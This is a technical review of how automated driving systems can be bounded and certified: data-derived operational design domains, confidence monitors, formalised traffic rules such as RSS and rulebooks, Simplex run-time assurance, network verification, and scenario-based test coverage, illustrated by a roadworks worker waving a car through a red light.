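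Separating the operational design domain (ODD) from the operating rules does little harm when engineers write the rules. If the ODD is one city, they program the car with that city's law, so the geographic limit in effect determines which rules the car follows. A car that infers its rules has no such link. If the city bans right turns on red from 1 January, the streets, weather and traffic all remain within the ODD, so the certificate still appears to apply. But whether the car obeys the ban depends on whether it detects a sign, or on which edition of the handbook it retrieves. The same problem arises, with less warning, when police send traffic the wrong way down a one-way street for an afternoon.

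Both documents allow manufacturers to extend the taxonomy, so they could add a fourth group for rules. It would cover the edition of the driving code, the source of temporary traffic orders and the people whose signals the car may follow. Software can easily compare an edition number or check that a data feed is working, but checking a person's authority is much harder. To determine whether it is inside this part of its ODD, the car has to identify whether a person beside traffic cones is a worker entitled to direct traffic, and that is the judgement in doubt. A rain sensor works independently of the driving model, but no comparable sensor exists for legal authority.

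### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts struggle even with physical conditions when many of them interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, tried to derive the boundary from records of past operation instead. Their method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, such as speed or altitude. It centres a bell-shaped function on each point, with a value of 1 at the point and values near 0 far away. For a new condition *x*, the function centred on recorded point *i* gives an affinity *αᵢ*(*x*), and the method combines them:

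*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

If a new condition has an affinity of 0.6 to each of two recorded points and almost none to the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside the ODD if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues used held-back records to set the threshold so that it would exclude no more than about 10% of future conditions from the same source. The affinity functions are wide where records are dense and narrow around isolated records, so a new condition must be closer to an isolated record to count as inside. If engineers have examples of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the method narrows nearby functions until those examples fall clearly below the threshold.

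The main test used an aircraft collision-avoidance system, which describes each encounter with a short list of numbers. The test data had 622,110 recorded points for the vertical part of the system and 385,925 for the horizontal part. The true ODD was known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the derived one against it on a million sampled conditions. They drew half of these from slightly enlarged versions of the full parameter ranges and produced the other half by slightly shifting recorded points.

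A separate experiment on the vertical data treated one region as outside the ODD and tested whether the derived boundary excluded it. The experiment compared this boundary with a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. In the table, a false alarm is a condition inside the ODD that a method rejects, and a miss is a condition outside the ODD that it accepts.

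| Test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical system, threshold set for 10% exclusion | 40.8% | below about 2.2% |
| Horizontal system, threshold set for 10% exclusion | 53.9% | below about 1.3% |
| Excluded region, convex hull | – | 54.7% |
| Excluded region, new method without examples from the region | – | 4.2% |
| Excluded region, new method with examples from the region | – | 0.55% |

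The false-alarm rates follow from the reported recall, which is the share of permitted conditions that the method accepted. The limits on misses in the top two rows follow from the finding that more than 99% of accepted conditions were in fact permitted.

The false-alarm rates are far above 10% because the aircraft records contain no data for large parts of the permitted range, which the test samples covered. Loosening the threshold helps only a little. Even at the lowest setting above zero, the method rejected 37% of permitted conditions for the vertical system and 35% for the horizontal one.

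Christensen and colleagues state that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet often passes red lights without a crash when other road users wave its vehicles through, the derived ODD would include that manoeuvre. They did not test what happens when conditions change between development and use, or when examples are mislabelled.

The method would also be hard to transfer to a street scene. In a synthetic test with five dimensions and sparse data, the overlap between the derived and true regions at a fixed threshold was at most 3% with the standard width setting and as much as 59% with another. A camera image has far more dimensions. The method needs a meaningful way to measure the distance between conditions. This is simple for speeds, but images of a worker with a flag and a worker without one may differ by only a few pixels and have opposite legal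 effects.

### Confidence scores tied to the ODD

A monitor can also estimate how much to trust the system in current conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, built such a monitor for the object detector in an automated valet parking system.

Researchers began with a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and used a fault tree to trace its causes to conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. They divided each condition into numerical bands. For instance, heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst class of fog has visibility below 60 m. They then converted the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first tables, and engineers can revise them from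 simulation. The network also represents how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how thorough the testing was, and how much the detector's output varies when parts of its neural network are switched off at random.

While the car drives, the monitor enters the observed conditions and recalculates the probability that the detector is working properly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector is right 99% of the time in dry weather and 90% in rain, and that it rains 20% of the time. Without weather information, this probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.90, or 97.2%. When a sensor reports rain, it drops to 90%, and the car could slow down or stop.

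Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated this in the CARLA driving simulator, changing the weather as the car drove while the network produced confidence scores. The demonstration shows that the calculation can run in a control loop. It gives no evidence that a low score predicts a failure, because they did not measure false alarms or misses.

Their work also shows why people should review boundaries that software derives from data. They used decision trees, which split data by successive yes-or-no conditions, to refine the ODD from simulation records. For the same light and visibility, one resulting rule places every speed above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm per hour. The rules therefore contradict each other for a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain.

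The score also covers only the object detector, so it could be high on a clear day at the roadworks even if the driving model had misread the wave.

### Whether a car can tell that it has left

Judging by the aircraft figures, a monitor seems able to catch most departures from an ODD when a few numbers describe the conditions, but it also raises many false alarms. There is no equivalent measurement here for rules or authority on the road.

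Even optimistic error rates would cause trouble in roadworks. Assume that a monitor misses 4% of situations outside the ODD and raises a false alarm in 10% of those inside. Assume also that 10 of every 1,000 passages through roadworks involve someone directing traffic in a way the ODD does not cover. On average, the monitor would catch 9.6 of those 10 but raise 99 false alarms in the other 990, so about one alarm in eleven would be genuine. If every alarm stops the car, the fleet would stop about 109 times per 1,000 passages. If each alarm instead calls a remote operator, the operator would soon learn that most calls are needless.

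A learned detector might recognise unfamiliar situations better and so reduce both errors. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison because a neural detector needs its own training and assurance and, in their view, its own ODD. The manufacturer would then have to show that the detector recognises when it has left that second ODD.

### Narrow limits and general ability

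These difficulties favour a narrow ODD, where the system has less to recognise. Khastgir gives a real example from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The ODD allowed only shared space, with wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm per hour. It marked every entry for traffic signs as not applicable, and the vehicle had few traffic rules to infer. Testers could cover the whole site in most of the permitted weather, and a failure within those limits would plainly contradict the claim that the vehicle could operate in them.

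A manufacturer that sells a handbook-reading system such as LLaDA on its ability to generalise can object that limits based on road type and rainfall are arbitrary. The system may drive competently in a city 500 km away but fail at the next set of roadworks because a worker uses an unusual gesture. The limits would then exclude safe driving and allow unsafe driving.

The objection is sound about the shape of the boundary, but it does not justify approving a system without a boundary. ISO 34503 treats an ODD as unlimited only for level 5 systems, which can drive everywhere. A manufacturer that claimed an unlimited ODD would need evidence from a sample that represents everywhere. An authority can impose a boundary even if the system may be able to operate beyond it. It could begin with one city and one edition of that city's driving code, then extend the approval as evidence accumulates. Khastgir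 expected ODDs to grow gradually like this during development.

The authority could also limit what the car does. The 2020 specification lets an ODD include the vehicle's behavioural capabilities, such as turning or changing lanes. The sample ODD could therefore exclude passing a red light on a hand signal unless a remote operator approves it. A behaviour monitor could enforce this from the light's colour and the car's position, without determining whether the worker was authorised to give the signal. The car would sometimes wait at a light that a human driver would lawfully pass, and the manufacturer would have to show that it could wait there safely.

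## Written rules as a check on inferred ones

A monitor that holds a car at a red light enforces a rule that an engineer wrote, even if the driving model has inferred a different one. Engineers could extend this idea to much of traffic law by writing the law in a form that a computer can evaluate. They could then check each planned path against it while the car drives, or try to prove beforehand that the model will not break it. Both methods can cover every case that fits a description, including cases that never occurred in a road test.

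### From statute to formula

Traffic law needs interpretation before a computer can evaluate it. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) call the rules fuzzy and rewrite a set of dual carriageway rules in linear temporal logic. In this notation, G means a statement always holds, and F means it eventually holds.

Take the German rule on following distance. Section 4(1) of the road traffic regulations requires drivers, as a general rule, to leave enough room to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes without warning. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, start by replacing "enough room" with a number. Let the car drive at speed *v* and the vehicle ahead at speed *w*. The car takes *ρ* seconds to react and then brakes at rate *b*, while the vehicle ahead brakes at rate *B*. The required distance is:

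*d* = *vρ* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the vehicle ahead covers. The rule then becomes:

G ( vehicle ahead of car → gap between them > *d* )

Under this rule, the gap to any vehicle ahead must exceed *d* at every moment of the planning period. A program can check this for any recorded or planned path.

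The translation involves several choices. It changes the statute's "as a general rule" to "always". For simplicity, Lin and colleagues leave out a condition about vehicles that have just cut in. The braking rates come from engineers, since the law gives none. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, found that the 1968 *Convention on Road Traffic* also does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

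Vaguer rules require bolder interpretation. Another German rule forbids abrupt braking without reason, and Lin and colleagues count braking as justified when the car is carrying out its own fail-safe manoeuvre. A computer can easily check whether braking meets that definition, but a court would probably ask what was on the road.

### Ranking rules that conflict

Two sensible rules can conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s, too close to the vehicle ahead. It could not keep a safe distance, as one rule required, without braking abruptly, which the other prohibited. No proposed action satisfied both rules, so the system fell back on a fail-safe stop.

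*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to handle such conflicts, developed for the self-driving car company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time spent above 45, so a car that has to break the limit can still keep its score low by doing so only briefly.

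The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it may leave some pairs unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with an obstacle in the lane. Three of the possible paths score as follows:

| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane line | Passes too close |
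|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go around across the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If "do not get blocked" ranks highest, squeezing past the obstacle and going around it are both better than staying behind it. The rulebook doesn't determine which of the two is better until somebody ranks lane keeping against clearance. The car squeezes past if lane keeping ranks higher and goes around if clearance does.

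For the car at the roadworks, engineers could rank "follow the signal of an authorised person" above "stop at a red light". The car would then drive on, because waiting would violate the higher rule and driving on would violate only the lower one. A traffic lawyer could read and dispute that ranking.

Amending a rulebook after approval is harder. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change preserve every strict preference the rulebook already expressed: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule at the bottom. A rule about road workers has to go above the red-light rule to have any effect, so the proof does not cover it. An authority that had approved the old rulebook would have to examine how the new rule affects every rule ranked below it.

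*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses rulebooks in a controller that recalculates the car's path as it drives.

### A minimum following distance

The best-known formal rule for automated driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. No driver can rule out every crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can be hit from either side whatever its driver does. Drivers therefore make reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

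For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols, with values for an example, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Minimum gap between the rear car's front and the front car's back | to be found |
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
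| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Least braking the rear car applies afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| *B* | Greatest braking assumed of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The rear car covers 10 m in the response time at its original speed, plus 0.25 m because it may be accelerating. By then it is travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8, or 55.1 m, to stop. The front car needs 20²/16, or 25 m. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m, which is roughly two seconds of driving.

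Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that follows this rule never hits the car ahead. The proof starts when the gap is safe and moves to the next moment when it becomes unsafe. From then on, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a* for *ρ* seconds and must then brake at *b* or more. The formula for *d* guarantees that it cannot reach the front car while doing so. Either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops and waits, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a formal verification of RSS, with one safety theorem for cars driving in the same direction and another for cars driving towards each other.

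The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. If the front car hits a parked lorry and stops dead, its 25 m stopping distance falls to zero, and the rear car would have needed a gap of 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because a car that always allowed for such a stop would obstruct traffic. They argue that regulators should set the parameters. These strongly affect the minimum gap, which falls from 40.4 m to 22 m if the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

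Two careful formalisations of the same common-sense rule can also disagree. The German formula is the RSS formula without the acceleration term, and with the same values it gives 35 m. A car 37 m behind another would comply with Lin and colleagues' version of the law but violate RSS.

### A simple monitor around a complex planner

Engineers can enforce formulas like these on an unverified planner through run-time assurance, whose classic form is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a learned planner, normally drives but comes with no guarantee. A simple safe controller can take over, and a monitor switches between the two.

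The monitor relies on what *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) calls recoverable states. If the safe controller takes over in a recoverable state, the system will stay within its permitted limits from then on. In each control cycle, the monitor calculates whether the car would still be safe if the planner kept control for one more interval and the safe controller then took over. If so, the planner continues. Otherwise the monitor switches to the safe controller at once.

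At 20 m/s, a monitor using the RSS values above would not override the planner at a gap of 60 m but would start braking at 40 m. The engineer has to verify a formula, a switch and a braking routine, and need not claim anything about the planner. An authority can then base its certificate on parts small enough to examine.

ASTM International set out this approach for aircraft in F3269, a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of systems with complex functions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safe controller performs one predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

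Engineers disagree about how much of the system to verify in advance. Some verify only the monitor and the safe controller. Others verify neither controller beforehand and instead check during operation that a safe backup path exists. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that this second approach is safe. In one of the paper's case studies, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands.

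*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for the risk that remains after testing and verification. On the road, Simplex faces two difficulties that the aircraft example largely avoids. First, a car that brakes may stop on a tram line or in front of an ambulance, whereas an aircraft that pulls up usually has empty sky above it. Second, the monitor must locate everything around the car. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) points out that a run-time check built on a learned system's own predictions of other road users inherits the limitations of those predictions. If the planner and the monitor share a camera model that misses a cyclist, both will treat the road as clear.

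### What monitors have achieved in simulation

Learned planners could be better at following explicit rules. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested driving systems in 29 types of simulated situation involving traffic signs and scored them jointly on obeying the rule and completing the route. Standard planners scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. Reference systems that were directly given the applicable rule obeyed it 94% to 98% of the time, and most of their remaining failures were in completing the route. A written rule therefore helps a great deal once the right one has been selected.

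*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding a rule monitor to a learned driver. The driver was a vision-language model that chose about once a second whether to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The monitor predicted the next few steps for each choice. If the model's choice would break a temporal-logic formula and another road user was close, the monitor substituted the choice that satisfied the formula by the widest margin. The table shows the results on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated routes, with the monitor at its strictest setting.

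| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 14 | 4 |
| Red-light violations | 13 | 3 |
| Completed routes | 32 | 30 |

Between 4 and 9 collisions remained under five looser settings, so the benefit does not depend on one particular setting. The number of completed routes fell only slightly.

Nukapotula and colleagues extracted the formula from recordings of human driving, all of which they assumed to be acceptable, rather than from a statute. They created bad examples by altering the recordings, such as by making a car speed or run a red light, and then searched for a formula that separated these from the originals. The search produced minimum distances, speed caps and a rule to stop at red lights.

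Extracting rules this way saves the work of writing them, but the result still depends on what people thought to include. In a parallel test with recordings of a pavement robot, the researchers withheld the altered examples for one kind of violation at a time. For two of the four kinds, the new formula lost at least 90% of the gain in detection that those examples had provided. If nobody alters a recording to show a car ignoring a worker's signal, the formula is unlikely to contain a rule about workers.

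Stricter rules can lead to more rejected actions. SanDRA, the system from Lin and colleagues, prompts a language model for a ranked list of up to three actions. It then calculates every position the car could reach while carrying out each action and obeying the formal rules. If no position remains at some future step, SanDRA rejects the action. If it rejects all of them, the car makes a fail-safe stop.

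On simulated motorways, the version that allowed for all the expected movements of other vehicles had no collisions, with or without traffic rules in the check. Adding three German rules increased the share of time the car complied with all three from roughly half to two thirds. It also raised the share of steps spent on fail-safe actions from between 4% and 8% to about 26%, and shortened the distance travelled by 16% to 25%. These drawbacks were partly due to the test itself, because most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. In a separate test, writing the same rules into the language model's instructions only slightly changed how often it proposed a safe action.

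When a monitor rejects a path, it can also trigger a search for another one instead of just stopping the car. In the system described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), a language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, reversing or steering around an obstacle, and fixed rules check each new path before the car follows it. The check uses a separate detection module, which partly addresses the problem of shared blind spots. The system improved all three driving models in its main test and nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals, although some runs ended with the car stationary because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre.

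These results come from simulators, where a monitor may receive better information than a real car could provide. In *Timed Rule-Based Supervision of an End-to-End Autonomous Parking Policy*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used hand-written rules to raise a learned parking system's success rate from 85% to 98%. The supervisor that applied the rules read the car's exact position from the simulator, and the researchers had tuned its thresholds by hand to failures they observed in a single car park. They state that the result is not a formal guarantee and may not carry over to other car parks.

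### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers can try to prove something about a network instead of surrounding it with a monitor. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for four small end-to-end networks that steer a simulated car from a single camera. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 artificial neurons. The car drove at a constant 20 mph on a highway and an urban arterial road, and the study left out the intersections.

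The proof covers a precisely defined range of images. At each of many points along the road, the researchers captured one image in clear conditions and another from the same position in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blended the two:

image(*s*) = clear + *s* × (degraded − clear), with *s* from 0 to 1

A method called bound propagation passes this whole range through the network's layers to calculate limits that the steering cannot exceed, though the limits may be wider than necessary. The researchers averaged the steering change along the road and compared it with a tolerance of 0.84 degrees. An error of that size, held for 1.85 seconds, would move the car across the 67 cm between it and the edge of its lane.

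Excluding clear weather, where the comparison is trivial, there were 12 combinations of network and condition. The method certified five, and the car kept to its lane in all five in simulation. The car left its lane in five of the seven combinations that the method did not certify. In the other two, it drove safely when the fog or darkness was uniform, but the method found patterns of fog or darkness, varying in strength along the road, that would push the average error past the tolerance.

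The calculation also found two cases on the arterial road where the average error was within tolerance at full fog or full low sun but exceeded it at 41% or 60% strength. Checking only the full-strength images would have missed both. Ghalan and colleagues think these intermediate peaks are why both cars left their lanes in the simulator. But the fog or sun was at full strength when the cars failed, so the peaks do not fully explain the failures. Tests at intermediate strengths are still to come.

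The proof limits only how far bad visibility can shift the steering from its clear-weather value, and the clear-weather steering could itself be wrong. A blend of two images may also look different from real fog of medium density. Ghalan and colleagues stress that "certified" here is a mathematical term and does not mean approval for road use. The method needs more computation as networks get larger, which is why they trained small ones. A vision-language-action model such as Alpamayo is far larger.

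Faster computers alone would not extend the method to inferred rules. To prove that a car proceeds whenever an authorised worker waves it on, somebody would have to define mathematically the set of all images that show an authorised worker waving, which is the specification that was missing in the first place.

### The worker at the red light

A simple monitor at the roadworks might enforce this formula:

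G ( red light → car does not enter junction )

When the worker with the red flag waves the car on, the model correctly infers that the car may go, but the monitor stops it. Stopping is the wrong action, even though every verified part worked as intended. A second formula, which forbids crossing the centre line, would also have blocked the manoeuvre.

The obvious repair is an exception:

G ( red light and no authorised signal → car does not enter junction )

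Once it is known whether there is an authorised signal, this formula is as easy to evaluate as the old one. A learned model that recognises people, flags and gestures checks for that signal, so the certificate no longer depends only on simple components.

The recogniser would also have to be very accurate. If a worker overrides one red light in 10,000, and the recogniser reports a signal that isn't there at one light in 1,000, the monitor would lift the ban wrongly about ten times for every time it did so lawfully. The driving model might still wait on those ten occasions, but the written rule would no longer prevent a mistake. If the exception applied only at officially registered roadworks, and one red light in 100 were at such a site, the monitor would lift the ban wrongly about once for every ten times it did so lawfully. However, the recogniser's error rate is likely to be higher there,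 because people at roadworks often move their arms as they work.

Engineers could instead leave the exception out and have the car wait until a remote operator releases it. This keeps the monitor simple and prevents the more dangerous mistake of passing a red light in response to a courtesy wave.

Alternatively, the monitor could check only physical limits, such as distance and speed, and leave the model to determine what is permitted. This monitor would let the car pass the red light if the junction was clear and stop it if cross traffic was approaching. The certificate would support a claim about avoiding collisions, but not about obeying the law. For a car that must operate without remote help, that is probably the most a simple monitor can support.

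### Whether "due care" can become a formula

A deeper objection is that legislators left terms like "due care" open in much of traffic law so that courts could apply them to cases nobody foresaw, whereas a formula fixes their meaning in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the social norms behind the duty of care change over time and become clearer as courts decide cases. They present RSS as one interpretation of that duty, and a court could later find that a 40 m gap was careless in the circumstances.

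Supporters of formal rules can reply that every automated car follows some interpretation of due care, and that a written one is easier to challenge. A regulator who reads that *B* is 8 m/s² can object that modern cars brake harder. A frozen model may contain the same assumption, but nobody can look it up. Written parameters can also vary with conditions, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest different values for wet or icy roads.

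The reply is convincing for the parts of due care that depend only on distance, speed and time. RSS also covers reckless cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. None of its five basic rules concerns who may direct traffic, and it is hard to see how a formula of this type could make a car slow down for a worker who seems not to have noticed it.

Translating statutes automatically would not remove the difficulty. Jian and colleagues use language models to derive machine-checkable requirements from traffic law, which could greatly reduce the work of covering many jurisdictions, but their method still assigns some provisions to the wrong road situations. A monitor built from unchecked assignments would enforce those provisions in the wrong places. Because the monitor can overrule the planner, it would do so even when the model had inferred the right rule.

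## Scenario-based testing

Engineers can express only some parts of driving as formulas. For the rest, testers observe how the vehicle behaves in specific situations. In scenario-based testing, they choose these situations beforehand instead of waiting for a test fleet to encounter them. If a car encounters a worker overriding a red light once every 5,000 km, as assumed earlier, a fleet would have to drive 500,000 km to record 100 such encounters. A tester could stage the same number in a few days with an actor and a closed road.

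### Three levels of description

Testers describe scenarios at three levels, which Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, define for autonomous systems in general. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario turns the description into parameters, each with a range and a distribution of values. A concrete scenario gives every parameter one value, and it is the only kind a tester can run. For the roadworks, with ranges invented for illustration, the levels might look like this:

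| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Functional | At roadworks, a worker signals the car to pass a red light |
| Logical | Car's speed 10–50 km/h; light 10–50,000 lux; worker 0–3 m from the lane; next crossing vehicle 2–20 s away; signal made with a red flag, a paddle or an empty hand |
| Concrete | 30 km/h; 2,000 lux; 1 m; 8 s; red flag |

Under the Swedish ranking described at the start, the worker's authority depends on the flag, so the rule changes within the logical scenario, although the scenario does not show this. Testers therefore have to split the scenario wherever the law changes the correct response.

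*TrafficSignBench*, the sign-compliance test mentioned earlier, generates 29,000 concrete scenarios from 29 functional types. For each type, it places a sign on 100 sections of real Moscow street map, then makes ten versions of each placement by varying the starting lane, route length, initial speed, traffic density and behaviour of other vehicles. It reserves 5,800 of the scenarios for testing.

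### Where scenarios come from

Recordings of real traffic supply realistic scenes and indicate how often each kind occurs, but somebody has to find the unusual ones among many hours of ordinary driving. In *GeoDrive-Bench*, Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026) searched recordings from six countries for scenes in which local law changes the correct action. They defined 13 categories, such as turning on red, and wrote down each country's rule. An object detector kept the frames that matched keywords from these entries, such as "stop line", and a vision-language model checked those frames. This method works well for collecting many examples of a known situation, but it misses scenes that match none of the chosen keywords.

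Experts can describe situations that no fleet has recorded. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), a method paper from DGITM, the French transport administration, discusses how lists of functional scenarios help cover reasonably foreseeable situations. One such list, *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, starts from the scenarios in the European Union's regulation, which mostly involve the automated vehicle and one other road user. It adds vehicles that hide someone from view or block the manoeuvre. The roadworks scenario needs at least three participants: the car, the worker and the cross traffic.

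A program can also search for difficult scenarios by repeatedly changing one and keeping the versions that bring the car closest to failure. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a platform in which surrounding vehicles behave adversarially towards the car under test. Two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, performed notably worse in this traffic than in steady traffic.

Hodge and colleagues used language models running on a laptop for the search. One model writes scenarios as structured text, in batches of four, and a second model from a different developer criticises them. The first model revises the scenarios and a simulator runs them. If the results show many crashes or few completed tasks, the program prompts for similar scenarios; otherwise, it prompts for scenarios unlike the recent ones. The researchers used two different models because a single model showed confirmation bias when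 reviewing its own scenarios. They report that the method found more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods.

The tested system was a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles, so the result demonstrates the search method but provides little evidence about cars. The search also depended on failures that a program can count, namely collisions and tiles visited out of order. At the roadworks, it would find an unlawful pass through the red light only if the scenario file recorded whether the worker had authority. A search is also limited to what the file format describes. Here the format listed obstacle positions, obstacle sizes and tile numbers, so the search could not have found a failure caused by the colour of the floor.

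### Simulators, tracks and roads

A simulator can run thousands of scenarios, including ones that would injure people. A track test uses the real cameras, computer and brakes, and an actor as the worker, but allows far fewer runs. On public roads the workers and their gestures are real, but the tester can't arrange for them to appear. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm summary, manufacturers are expected to use all three under the new UN rules, while regulators audit the scenario analysis behind the tests.

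Simulation tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the model plans from recorded images, and its plan doesn't affect what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the chosen path and generates new images from there, so early errors affect the rest of the drive. *LaWanle* (2026) compared the two for turns. Leading end-to-end models that turned correctly on NAVSIM, a test that scores four-second plans, passed only 36% of turns on average in closed loop, even under a relaxed pass rule. The best passed 68%. An authority that relied on open-loop scores would therefore greatly overestimate how well these models turn.

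Scoring rules can mislead too. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, has become the default closed-loop test for end-to-end models. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that its comfort thresholds came from elsewhere, and that earlier work had not examined whether they still measured comfort in a closed-loop simulator. The test software also supplies the target points that show a model its route, and these can differ from those it had in training. A model could then score lower for reasons unrelated to its driving.

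Authorities have to judge the simulator as well as the car. Sidley reports that the draft global technical regulation requires simulation tools to be credible and their limitations to be well understood, and that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. The European Commission's regulation on automated driving also sets criteria for assessing results from virtual tools.

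The basic way to check a simulator is to run the same concrete scenario in it and on a track, then compare the results. Motion is the easiest to check. If the car stops 1.5 m before the line on the track and 1.6 m before it in the simulator, the engineer knows the size of the error. For images, the engineer has to show that the driving model detects a flag about as often in generated pictures as in photographs taken in the same light. Simulated people are harder still to check. If the simulator has only one animation of a waving worker, repeated runs test the car's response only to that animation.

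Testers can avoid some of these problems by editing real recordings. In their study of driving models, Manalu and colleagues erased the object cited in a model's explanation of its action and ran the model again. Five people first rated the realism and quality of three editing tools, which averaged 4.61, 3.65 and 3.40 out of 5. The researchers also discarded edits that left clues, such as the red glare of a vanished car's tail lights. These checks show that people find the images convincing, but a neural network may still react to traces that people overlook. A tester could control for this by erasing an irrelevant object with the same tool and checking that the model's path stays the same.

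### Counting coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests include. Suppose testers describe roadworks by ten attributes, such as weather, light and type of signal, with four values each. The number of complete combinations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At one minute per run, a single simulator would need about two years to work through them. Testers therefore often settle for covering every pair of values, such as "rain" with "red flag". Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 combinations of values:

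45 × 16 = 720

Each run covers 45 of the 720 possible pairs of attribute values, one for each pair of attributes, so a few dozen well-chosen runs can cover them all. This is an efficient way to test if failures depend on only one or two conditions.

An average across test scenarios can hide a failure in one condition. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tested a driving model against rules from the UK Highway Code. After training on examples, the model complied with the safe-speed rule in every scenario with clear weather, wet roads, bends or pedestrians, and in 98.4% of those with poor visibility, but in only 43.6% of those with icy roads. If these six conditions counted equally, the average would be 90.3%. Testing under any coverage plan that includes icy roads would reveal this problem, and further training that rewarded compliance with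 the written rule eliminated it. The same training raised compliance with the safe-distance rule, which had been between 75% and 87%, by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

The exception at the roadworks depends on at least three conditions together: a red light, a red flag and a signal to proceed. Ten attributes form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680 combinations. Each run tests one combination from each group, so 30 runs can cover at most 3,600. They could cover every pair of values and still miss more than half of the three-way combinations, possibly including the one at the roadworks. A claim of "100% coverage" is therefore hard to interpret unless the manufacturer also states the attributes, their values and how many attributes it combined at a time.

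### The coverage clauses of Regulation No. 185

The draft UN regulation on automated driving, due to take effect in January 2027 as Regulation No. 185, makes coverage part of approval. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant clauses, but Foretellix sells software that measures coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. The authoritative wording is in the official text, which the United Nations published as document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137.

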